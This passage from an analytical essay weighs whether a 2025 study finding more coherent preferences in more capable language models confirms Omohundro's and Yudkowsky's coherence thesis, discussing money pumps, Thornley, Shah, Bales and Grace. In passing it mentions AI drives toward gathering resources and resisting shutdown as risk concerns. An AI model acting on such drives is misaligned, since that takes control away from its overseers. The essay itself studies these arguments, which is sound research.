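An agent that doesn't mind effort would do its best for either prize, so the result would mean little if the models had already been doing their best. But they produced better work 76.8% of the time when a direct appeal for effort was added, and 61.2% of the time when they were called "world-class" instead of "skilled". The tasks and judges could therefore detect improvements, and these were much larger than any effect of the fitted utilities.

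Some of the gap may exist because the models did not believe that an essay would decide whether people lived. Essays written under the promise of a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against essays for a competition with no stated prize, so the models did not ignore the consequences altogether. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and mentioning harm could lower the quality of a model's work whether or not it believed the promise.

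A model's preferences seem to predict some kinds of behavior better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a model's preferences matched its advice about donations and its pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. Advice about donations is close to the original questionnaire because both ask the model to judge which of several things is better, while performing a task well does not require such a judgment.

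This gap matters more for the coherence thesis than a few extra preference cycles would. Omohundro's chess robot is worrying because everything it does serves the same goal. A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked, without trying harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly, has coherent opinions but does not yet behave like the robot.

### A tested regularity

The 2025 study found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Anyone could have used that finding to make testable predictions about the 2026 results. Wang and colleagues' Quora experiment was a fair test, with new questions, many newer models and a different measure of capability, and the trend mostly held. It held up less well on the filtered GDPval tasks, and in the ladder experiment larger models had no consistent advantage. The evidence therefore best supports the fairly narrow claim that more capable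 models give fewer contradictory answers when they choose between clearly different options, at least until they approach the ceiling of the test.

A successful forecast supports whatever the forecaster used to make it. Someone in 2025 could have predicted the Quora result by extending the line on Mazeika and colleagues' plots, without having heard of money pumps or Omohundro, just as anyone could continue the pattern in Lange's alternating coin tosses without a theory. Because the forecast doesn't require the coherence argument, its success adds little support for that argument beyond making the original trend more certain.

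Testing the coherence thesis requires a prediction that follows from the thesis but not from extending the plotted line. One candidate is that utilities fitted in one setting should predict a model's choices in very different settings, and do so better as models become more capable. The studies of games, medical decisions and writing tasks come closest to testing this. They found substantial gaps between settings, but Yamin and colleagues tested only four models and Zhou and Ackerman only seven, too few to show whether the gaps narrow with capability. Gaps that did not narrow would count against the gradient claim but not the coherence thesis.

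## What had been predicted before 2025, and was the study a test of it?

When Mazeika and colleagues published their study in February 2025, supporters of the coherence thesis had been predicting rational AI for more than 17 years. Their predictions cover different kinds of system and depend on different conditions. None of the main ones specifies how capable a system should be when coherence appears, how fast coherence should increase, or when this should happen.

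### Omohundro's forecasts, 2007 to 2012

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicted that AI systems of any starting design, including neural networks, would converge on the rational agent of economics by improving themselves. He gave no date. He mentioned that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted an intelligence explosion within ten to forty years, and said he didn't know whether that was true.

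In the talk, Omohundro admitted that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of human behavior, but predicted that it would describe AIs much better. This comparison is testable, but the 2025 study doesn't test it, because only language models answered its questionnaire. One of the study's results hints at the opposite, since the hyperbolic curve that describes human impatience fitted more capable models better than less capable ones.

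Omohundro also explained why evolution leaves animals partly irrational. He gave the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's family car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered reflective bumpers, so natural selection had not removed the weakness. He argued that a self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in advance.

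Training a language model resembles evolution more than self-improvement in that it adjusts the model according to how it performs on training examples, and the model doesn't search its own preferences for loopholes. Omohundro's reasoning would then imply that language models are consistent in the kinds of choices that training covers and remain inconsistent in others. He didn't make this prediction, which would have been more detailed than the gradient claim. The 2025 study doesn't test it either, because the researchers didn't sort their questions by how often similar ones appear in training.

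Later in 2007, Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper about tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". One was that self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them, so a system without them would not necessarily refute him.

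In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same design through "learning and self-improvement". Language models learn, so a supporter can argue that the prediction covers them. But his explanation relies on systems improving themselves to avoid losses. A chatbot loses nothing when it contradicts itself about kayaks and horses in a questionnaire, so his explanation may give no reason to expect it to become more consistent.

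Omohundro also had in mind a system quite unlike a chatbot. In one sketch from these years, programmers give a chess program the rules and its goal in formal logic, and it improves by simulating games and looking for regularities. These early texts clearly state the coherence thesis, but they describe where self-improving systems will end up and contain little about weaker systems along the way.

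Omohundro came closer to the gradient claim a few years later. Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from his company, plots utility against computational resources and places a series of designs along the curve. He explained the series in a book chapter, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012). It starts from the fact that full rationality is usually too expensive. A fully rational agent would consider every sequence of actions it could take and every sequence of observations that could follow. With A possible actions, S possible observations and N moments of choice, the number of computational steps is on the order of:

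N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ

If all three numbers are 10, this comes to 10²¹ steps. Doubling the number of moments to 20 raises it to 2 × 10⁴¹.

Real systems therefore have to approximate the full calculation, and the best approximation depends on how much computing power they have. With almost none, the best design always takes the same action. With a little more, it reacts to what it senses. Further resources let it learn, then plan with a model of its surroundings, then reason about its own reasoning, and then redesign itself. With enough resources, it does the full calculation. According to Self-Aware Systems' chapter, utility never falls as resources grow, and each addition usually helps less than the one before.

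This describes gradual change driven by computing power, which is close to what AI researchers now call scale. But the curve measures how well the best possible design achieves its designer's aims, and a design can do this badly without being incoherent. In one of Omohundro's examples, an agent lives on a line with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right. Always moving left is fully rational there and takes no reasoning. The curve also cannot fall, because a system with more resources than it needs can leave the extra unused. Predicting that the curve won't fall is therefore not risky in Popper's sense, whereas the coherence of actual language models could have fallen as they grew.

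In the chapter, the designer of the first system in the series chooses a constant action because the system is too limited to do anything better. That explanation is hard to believe for a weak chatbot that answers "A" to every question, since the chatbot can already write a paragraph on a given topic. The two do behave alike, so a supporter might still see the decline of position bias as the next step in the series.

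### Yudkowsky, Arbital and Hendrycks

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* claims that if people cannot see a powerful machine intelligence defeating its own aims in a particular way, it must look to them as if it has the matching kind of coherence. This conditional is nearly a matter of logic, so the forecast is the assumption that powerful machines will stop making the mistakes people can see.

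An entry in Arbital, the reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote the essay, states this assumption explicitly, on the condition that the optimization is "strong enough and general enough". In a companion entry, he gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimization. No other early statement of the thesis seems to include a probability, and this one is only for the condition being met, so it does not indicate how coherent any given system should be.

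The Arbital entry also describes how the condition could fail. Developers might create a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power while preventing it from optimizing itself, and such a system might not look coherent. Some people would describe large language models almost exactly this way, while others would say that their training is itself strong and general optimization. The entry doesn't settle which description is right. A supporter could therefore have accounted for the 2025 result even if coherence had not risen with capability, by pointing to this exception.

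The gradient claim is somewhat easier to find in the work of AI Impacts. *Agency*, a web page that introduces the group's 2021 piece on coherence arguments, summarizes the piece as saying that there is probably a pressure to become more coherent "if you have preferences". Such a pressure can act on weak systems as well as strong ones, so we would expect coherence to rise gradually, although other pressures could hide the rise. The forecast covers only systems that have preferences, however, and many people believed before 2025 that language models had none of their own. Those people had no reason to apply the forecast to language models.

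Some people who knew these arguments expected them to fail for language models. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* claims that deep learning, the method behind language models, is unlikely to produce the coherence of an expected-utility maximizer. People therefore disagreed about whether the coherence thesis applied to deep learning, and a study could have counted against it.

In the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues cite two earlier papers by Dan Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, among earlier speculation that complex AIs might form goals and values nobody had programmed. One of the two, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), is their source for the more specific idea that selection could push AIs to spread other AIs like themselves.

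The study presents these as forecasts about whether AIs will have values and what those values will be. An AI could acquire values that nobody programmed and still contradict itself about them, so none of these forecasts is equivalent to any of the three claims about coherence. The researchers did test the idea about spreading similar AIs, but the models' preference for such outcomes barely rose with capability.

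### Ngo's question in 2021

The most relevant forecast came up in a 2021 written conversation, when Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had already been discussing Yudkowsky's argument, from around 2008, that AI could become vastly more capable by improving itself. Deep learning later produced powerful systems without self-improvement. Yudkowsky did not think this refuted him. He said he had never claimed that AI would reach human level through self-improvement, and that his argument about what it could do was still correct, although other things had happened first.

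Ngo replied that such a forecast assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will make the argument irrelevant. If that assumption is false, an argument that is correct about one subject is wrong about the subject that matters. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. The same objection applies to Omohundro's forecasts, which also depended on self-improvement. If language models became more coherent through ordinary training, he was right about the direction of change, but his main reason for expecting it did not apply.

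Ngo asked whether predictive successes in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space program was much deeper evidence. He said evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the moon. He had argued earlier that the coherent part of human thinking is simple, and that simple patterns carry over to very different situations. Apollo seems to have been his example of this, since people could weigh outcomes and likelihoods well enough to build rockets even though their ancestors had never needed to build them to survive.

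Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions, not for evidence in general. Yudkowsky said these are rare because common sense has usually made the same predictions already. For example, he said, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. He thought this was still real evidence, since without evolution organisms would have no reason to want sex rather than, say, to roll down hills. Ngo accepted that most of a theory's predictions would be familiar, but pointed out that evolutionary theory had also produced new ones. He said expected utility theory should have done the same if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed.

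Yudkowsky then made an advance prediction about an AI that is "a large blob of layers", trained until it starts solving lots of novel problems. He said it would tend to put weights on features of outcomes and on the different ways events might go. When its plans competed for limited resources, it would choose between them by roughly multiplying these weights.

Yudkowsky probably came closest before 2025 to predicting what Mazeika and colleagues found. A large language model is a large blob of layers, and the multiplication he described is the expected-utility rule, which the researchers tested with lotteries. He made the prediction more than three years before the study, without relying on self-improvement.

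Yudkowsky's prediction is still a version of the coherence thesis, and like the 2025 study, it is about AI. But it doesn't imply that coherence rises steadily, because he described only what happens once an AI solves many novel problems. He gave no way to tell when a system has reached that point, and he qualified the prediction with "by default, usually, roughly", which allows for a good deal of error. He was also describing how an AI divides resources among plans, while the 2025 study mostly asked models which outcomes they preferred. The 2026 experiments on medical decisions and writing tasks are closer to what he described, and their results were mixed.

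Ngo did not count the prediction as an answer, because nobody had yet been able to check it, and he asked again for successes. Yudkowsky gave everyday examples, such as a person who wants money and looks for a way around a regulation that blocks one source of it. He said his warnings about AI used the same kind of reasoning. Ngo objected that any theory can be made to fit things people already know. Yudkowsky replied that this happens only when somebody derives the predictions incorrectly, and Ngo answered that the question was whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly.

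They disagreed about how far people can trust themselves to judge such derivations. Ngo said that people easily overestimate how much the known facts favor an elegant theory, and that making falsifiable predictions is almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people have already seen what both can do. He said that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that because there were only two examples, it was a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

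They also disagreed about what would count as a successful prediction. Ngo said that probability theory had made many novel predictions through the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky responded that by this standard he could claim every useful algorithm based on expected utility as a successful prediction. He thought that would be too easy, invalid, and irrelevant to what goes on inside an advanced AI. Ngo found such examples better than nothing but unsatisfying, and they changed the subject without reaching agreement.

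In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky conceded that the theory's claims about people's wants and expectations were "Not advance predictions, but predictions nonetheless." He said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, but without one he held his views with less confidence than he would hold a law of thermodynamics. Although he was one of the best-known supporters of the coherence thesis and was pressed for a successful prediction, he did not claim one about an AI system. If he had expected language models to contradict themselves less as they improved, this would have been a natural time to mention it. His silence makes it harder to argue later that the trend was an obvious consequence of the theory, though it doesn't prove that he had no such expectation.

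### A prediction about bacteria

In the comments on the conversation, one reader asked what a nontrivial prediction from expected utility theory would look like. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered with a forecast about the metabolism of bacteria and said he had not seen any experimental results on it.

A bacterium needs several resources, including energy and the building blocks of proteins and membranes. It can often turn one substance into another and back again, because the supply of each in its surroundings varies. Wentworth predicted that the bacterium would not waste energy by running both conversions at once. More generally, he predicted that biologists should be able to give every substance a value, at any time, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

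Suppose that making B from A uses up one unit of energy, while turning B back into A releases nothing useful. Let A be worth 3 and a unit of energy 1. When B is scarce, it might be worth 5. The cell then makes B, since 3 + 1 is less than 5, and suppresses the reverse reaction, which would turn something worth 5 into something worth 3. When B is plentiful, it might be worth only 2, and the cell does the opposite. Running both reactions would require values v that satisfy:

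v(A) + v(energy) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these imply that energy is worth nothing or less, which is false for a living cell. A bacterium that ran both reactions would waste energy, like the agent that pays a dollar for each trade around a preference cycle.

Wentworth also sketched a prediction about uncertainty. A cell or animal that stores a resource such as fat should value it at a weighted average of its worth in the environments the organism may face next. If fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 otherwise, and the weight on famine is 40%, stored fat is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The same 40% should also explain how much the organism stores of everything else. The weights act as probabilities, so this prediction comes from expected utility theory and not just from the idea of consistent values.

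He expected many exceptions to his forecast in cells' signaling networks, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. He also expected that if a bacterium did run an apparently wasteful cycle, biologists who investigated would find that the cycle did something useful that they had not understood.

Another commenter complained that this made it sound as if no failure could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that the fallback was itself a prediction, and that an anomaly with no hidden benefit would count heavily against expected utility theory. Lakatos would have approved in principle, since the amended theory predicts a further fact that biologists can look for. But if they found no benefit, a defender of the theory could always say they had not looked hard enough. The theory would be less open to the complaint if Wentworth had specified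 how long to look.

The commenters then argued about whether a deep theory needs advance predictions. One compared expected utility theory to thermodynamics. If an engine seemed to exceed the efficiency limit set by thermodynamics, a physicist would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up the theory. The commenter who had complained about the fallback answered that a theory can be true and still be the wrong tool. Addition, for example, is never false, but it does not help with operations where order matters. Someone who applies utility theory to a new subject, such as AI, therefore has to show that it fits.

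A third commenter argued that anyone who doubts that a well-supported theory applies to AI should identify a specific difference that makes it fail, and that asking for successful predictions instead is a shortcut. This is reasonable for thermodynamics, which has passed a vast number of tests. It is less convincing for the coherence thesis because the specific differences are easy to name. For example, a bacterium that wastes energy may starve, whereas a chatbot has no money of its own to lose through a preference cycle.

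Nobody seems to have published a forecast about language models before 2025 that was as detailed as Wentworth's. A supporter could have predicted that preference cycles would become rarer as models improved, even among outcomes that were nearly alike. As a fallback, the supporter might have predicted that any remaining cycles would involve choices that training had never penalized. The 2025 study would have supported the general part of this forecast. The 2026 ladder experiment, in which larger models had no consistent advantage, would have counted against the part about similar outcomes, and the supporter would then have needed evidence for the fallback.

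### How the study presents its own result

Mazeika and colleagues did not set out to test any of these forecasts. They call their result surprising in both the abstract and the introduction, and they don't state in advance what they expected to find. They use decision theory's standard definitions of coherent preferences and expected utility, but do not discuss the argument that advanced AIs will come to satisfy them. They cite neither Omohundro's work nor Yudkowsky's 2017 essay. The only work by Yudkowsky they cite is *Corrigibility* (2015), a co-written paper about AI systems that accept correction from people.

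The researchers probably knew about the coherence argument all the same. They thank Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems* as EJT, for feedback and discussions. They also had a separate reason to expect some consistency. Earlier experiments had found that language models chose rationally in small tasks, such as dividing a budget, and the researchers describe these results as "hinting at deeper consistency".

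A supporter of the coherence thesis can see an advantage in this, because researchers who want to confirm a theory may choose questions, models and measures that favor it without noticing. Mazeika and colleagues seem to have had no such aim, and their treatment of discounting is good evidence of this. They called the shift toward hyperbolic discounting highly significant because it suggests that the models care about the distant future. They did not mention that such discounting can cost an agent money, which someone trying to support the coherence argument would have recognized as a problem.

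The researchers had an interest in finding coherence, even if they had no interest in vindicating Omohundro. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, which studies the risks of AI, and the paper proposes a research program for examining and controlling the values of AI systems. That program would have little purpose if language models had no coherent values.

A critic can reply that without a stated forecast there is nothing definite to confirm. The study reports many trends, and some fit the thesis better than others. Nobody listed in 2024 which of these trends the thesis implied, so a supporter can count the results on cycles and lotteries as successes and say that discounting and power were never part of the forecast. That may be correct, but readers have no record from before the study to check it against.

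Both points can be right. The researchers were not interested in the thesis, so they were less likely to bias the measurements toward it, but a forecast made beforehand would have limited how supporters of the thesis could interpret the results. The study is therefore a fairly good test of the claim that coherence rises with capability, which its results could have contradicted. It is a much weaker test of the longer argument about self-improvement and avoidable losses, because nobody had worked out what that argument implied about answers to a questionnaire.

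The researchers' surprise is also hard to interpret. If people who doubted the coherence thesis did not expect the trend, the trend is better evidence for the thesis. But if the thesis's supporters did not expect it either, it would be odd to give their theory credit for it. The paper records only its own authors' surprise, and nobody seems to have surveyed either group beforehand.

### Who has called it a confirmation?

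Few people seem to have argued in print that the 2025 study confirmed the coherence thesis, or that it failed to. One early announcement, on a forum whose readers often discuss AI risk, only reproduced the abstract. Anyone who knows Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's work can easily see the connection, but a published argument would have to show how the trend follows from what they wrote.

The Center for AI Safety did not claim a confirmation either, and its newsletter on the study does not mention any earlier forecast of the trend. The newsletter does contain a new forecast, that more advanced models "may display even stronger forms of goal-directed behavior". This predicts a direction for models released after the study, but the word "may" means that almost no result could contradict it. The newsletter bases the forecast on the structured preferences the researchers had just found, so even a clear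 success would not depend on the coherence argument.

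## Does the trend follow from the coherence theorems?

Crediting the coherence argument with predicting the 2025 trend requires showing how the trend follows from the mathematics behind the argument. The best-known result is the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries and has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. Suppose an agent prefers $5,000 to a parrot, and the parrot to a coffee mug. Under continuity, it would give up the parrot for a gamble between the $5,000 and the mug if the risk of getting the mug were small enough, and keep the parrot if that risk were large enough.

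An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's choices. We assign the $5,000 a utility of 1 and the mug a utility of 0. The agent will be indifferent between the parrot and a gamble that pays $5,000 with some probability and otherwise gives the mug. If that probability is one in three, the parrot has a utility of 1/3. (The scores of 10, 4 and 1 used earlier describe the same preferences, since 4 is a third of the way from 1 to 10.) Independence then lets us replace the parrot with this gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery over the three prizes therefore reduces to a single chance of winning the $5,000, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

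The theorem is therefore about how compactly someone can describe a set of choices. If a model satisfied the axioms, 500 numbers would determine its choices between all 124,750 pairs of outcomes in the 2025 study and among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. But the theorem does not imply that any agent satisfies the axioms, or that an agent loses anything by violating them. The coherence argument needs both claims, so its supporters have to justify them on other grounds.

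### An agent with incomplete preferences

Supporters often appeal to results they call coherence theorems. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the results they cite and found no proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from axioms and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses from combinations of bets, but they restrict what an agent may believe, not what it may prefer. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

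Money-pump arguments might fill the gap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave such arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity in a 2022 book, but they all assume completeness. Thornley therefore concentrated on whether a money pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

Suppose the person who is torn between law and music, and for whom an extra $100 makes no difference to the choice, has an offer from a law firm that includes a $100 bonus. They could swap it for a job in music, since they don't prefer the law job. They could then swap the music job for the same law job without the bonus, since they don't prefer music to that either. They would end up $100 worse off than if they had kept the original offer, so making both swaps is a dominated strategy.

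Unlike an agent with circular preferences, which wants each trade that ruins it, this person doesn't want either swap and can refuse one. Thornley proposed a rule that guarantees this: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the law job with the bonus for the music job, the person would refuse to switch to the law job without the bonus. The rule prevents the loss and leaves the preferences incomplete, so no utility function represents them.

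Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the coming offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule excludes Y, so the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X.

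An agent that prefers having $100 to not having it has a reason to object to the two harmful swaps together, even if it has no preference between the things exchanged in each. It is therefore unconvincing to reply that a trader could make the swaps on the agent's behalf because the agent should not object to either one.

A better reply is that the coherence thesis concerns only outward behavior. An agent that follows Thornley's rule for a long time will have turned down many options, and these past choices will increasingly restrict its later ones. To an observer, it may come to look like an agent with complete preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, similarly separates how advanced AI will behave, which he wants to model, from whether it will really decide by maximizing expected utility, which he takes to be Thornley's question. For his own purpose, he suspects that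 the money pump for completeness succeeds, though he does not argue this in detail.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Some of Thornley's critics use the term for any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a small example. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any situation to any other. If no series of moves can bring it back to where it started with less money, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and it assumes completeness by giving every move a price. Shah thinks people who describe such theorems in plain English can reasonably leave out some assumptions. Thornley replies that completeness is part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

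They agree about the mathematics, and this matters more for the 2025 trend than their disagreement does. Nobody disputes that an agent with a preference cycle can lose money in the right circumstances, and the decline in cycles is among the study's better-supported results. Thornley's objection mainly affects the claim about completeness, which the study could not test because it forced models to choose. The objection also weakens any attempt to derive the lottery results, since Gustafsson's money pump for independence depends on completeness.

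However, his rule doesn't plausibly describe the models in the study. An agent can follow the rule only if it remembers the options it has turned down, but the researchers sampled every answer separately.

### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018, Shah made a different objection, that every possible behavior maximizes the expected value of some utility function. To find one, take everything that has happened so far, call it the history h, and define:

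U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does then gets the highest possible score. A robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximizer of this function. An agent that loses money in a money pump is one too, if we describe its options finely enough. Bales gives the example of someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a second penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This person may like bananas best at the first trade, carrots at the second and apples at the third. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveler, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

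If the coherence thesis means only that advanced AI will maximize some utility function, it is true of every machine ever built, and no experiment could provide evidence for or against it. Shah himself was objecting to the inference from coherence to danger. A twitching robot maximizes some utility function but does not gather resources or resist shutdown, so an AI that maximizes one will not necessarily do these things either. Ngo discussed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, although he thought the issue was more complicated.

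A reply called *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, but points out that modeling an object this way is not always a good idea. The twitching robot's utility function is only a list of its twitches, so anyone who could write it down would already know everything the robot was going to do. The author argues that when it makes sense to model something as an expected-utility maximizer, its behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

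The 2025 measurements avoid Shah's objection in a similar way, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes before asking questions. They treated a kayak as the same outcome whether the alternative was a horse or an asteroid impact. If they had counted "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" as a separate outcome, no set of answers could have contained a cycle. With a fixed list, a model could fail the test for coherence, as the simulated coin flipper did. The fitted utilities also had to predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, which a list of past answers could not do.

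One example people use to illustrate Shah's point is an agent that always takes the option labeled "A". Such an agent is perfectly coherent in the loose sense, since it maximizes a utility function that rewards choosing A. A language model with extreme position bias behaves the same way. The scale trend shows that the choices of stronger models depend more on the events described and less on other features of the question, such as the order of the options. It does not show that only stronger models maximize a utility function, because a model with extreme position bias does too.

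The theorem applies to any set of outcomes, including whole histories of the universe, so it cannot justify the researchers' choice of outcomes. They used short descriptions of events, which adds a separate assumption about what language models have preferences about. That assumption is reasonable, but the theorem can't be connected to the study without it.

Coherence can also be tested in a simple setting where the parts of an agent's behavior have to fit together. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* starts with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If the program stores its results, anyone can check whether they add up correctly. Mazeika and colleagues' test with Bob's promotion similarly checked whether the value a model gave to hard work fitted the values it gave to the results.

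### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if incoherent agents can lose money, advanced AI might tolerate the risk. Bales treats this as a separate premise of the coherence argument and rejects it. He notes that successful organizations often make decisions in ways that produce cycles. Suppose three board members rank three plans as follows:

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
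| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Suppose Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many company boards decide by majority vote even though their companies face fierce competition, so either such cycles rarely do much harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

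According to Bales, protection from money pumps is worth less than it seems. An agent loses money this way only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to do so. A person who wants to exploit an AI can also lie to it, threaten it or trade against it with better information about the stock market, and coherent preferences do not prevent any of this.

Removing cycles from an AI's preferences takes work that could go into something more useful, such as teaching the AI about finance. As Omohundro also recognized, calculating expected utilities exactly usually takes too much computation, although an approximation may be feasible.

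Bales describes a further drawback that is relevant to Omohundro's self-improving systems. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and wants to build a coherent successor. It has to leave out one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse. An incoherent system may therefore have a reason not to fix its own incoherence.

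Bales also doubts that the pressure always favors coherence as agents become more intelligent. A more intelligent agent can notice finer differences between situations and form preferences about them, so it can have more preferences to keep consistent. Some evidence suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. He does not consider any of this decisive.

No one has found a money pump for the continuity axiom either, meaning a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. The agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny each time, though the trade may look foolish.

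Bales settles on a weaker claim, that development will push advanced AI closer to expected-utility maximization than it would otherwise be. He expects the push to be strongest in situations the AI often encounters, above all those where someone might exploit it. This claim gives little reason to expect the 2025 result, because nobody could exploit a model through its answers to the questionnaire.

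Grace agrees with Shah that coherence rules out no behavior, but she thinks this is the wrong test, because a pressure can make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's real preferences as well as on what it does.

In one of her examples, a digital assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. Shah could find a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the assistant only wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

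The pressure could act on the agent itself, on the process that creates it, or through competition with more coherent agents. AI Impacts lists conditions that have to hold before an agent will reform itself:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss makes it want to become coherent, and not, for instance, conclude that losing money must be good.
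- It can change its own preferences.

A language model answering the 2025 questionnaire meets few if any of these conditions. It cannot see its other answers, it has nothing to lose, and it cannot retrain itself. Developers are in a better position, since they can compare a model's answers and change its training. But AI Impacts is less sure that coherence is a separate motive for them. They may want the AI to share their preferences, which would make it only as coherent as they are.

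If an agent is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, Grace also guesses that the pressure would make it settle on a single price, such as twelve. She thinks the agent is much less likely to acquire a strange new preference that happens to be consistent.

Her guess could be tested on language models. GPT-4o tends to answer "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. If it does the same across a range of prices, that range should be narrower in more capable models. The 2025 study did not report this comparison.

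### From costly cycles to a questionnaire

The decline in preference cycles is the easiest part of the trend to derive, since the theorem about cycles is not in dispute. A supporter could argue as follows:

1. An agent with a preference cycle can lose things that it values.
2. Language models have preferences about the kinds of events in the questionnaire.
3. Training penalizes inconsistency in these preferences.
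4. Larger models respond more to the penalty.
5. The consistency that they learn extends to choices that training did not cover.
6. Answers to hypothetical questions express the same preferences that guide a model's actions.
7. Larger models will therefore give answers with fewer cycles when they choose between hypothetical outcomes.

Step 1 comes from the theorem. Steps 2 to 6 are auxiliary assumptions, and the case for saying the trend was predicted depends on how many of them people had stated before 2025.

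AI Impacts limited its 2021 forecast to systems that have preferences, and did not claim that language models do. The 2025 results are some evidence that capable models have preferences, but the weakest models may have had hardly any about the outcomes tested. In that case, part of the trend comes from models acquiring preferences, whereas the coherence argument is about agents that already have preferences and make them consistent.

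**Training penalizes inconsistency.** Arbital and Grace both stated a general form of this assumption before 2025, but they were writing about behavior that wastes resources. The assumption has to be broadened to cover contradictory answers to a questionnaire.

It is also doubtful that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text by many different people, penalizes incoherent preferences. If Alice, Bob and Carol had each written about plans X, Y and Z, a model that reproduced the most common opinion on each pair would have a preference cycle, and a model without one would predict their writing less well. Later training may do more to remove contradictions. But if it scores each answer separately, it won't penalize a cycle spread over three conversations unless the scores themselves follow a consistent ranking.

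**Larger models respond more to the penalty.** The argument for the trend depends mostly on this assumption. A preference cycle is just as exploitable in a model with one billion parameters as in one with a hundred billion, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Arbital's path to coherence through more optimization and Omohundro's 2012 series of designs come close to this assumption, but neither concerns the size of a trained model.

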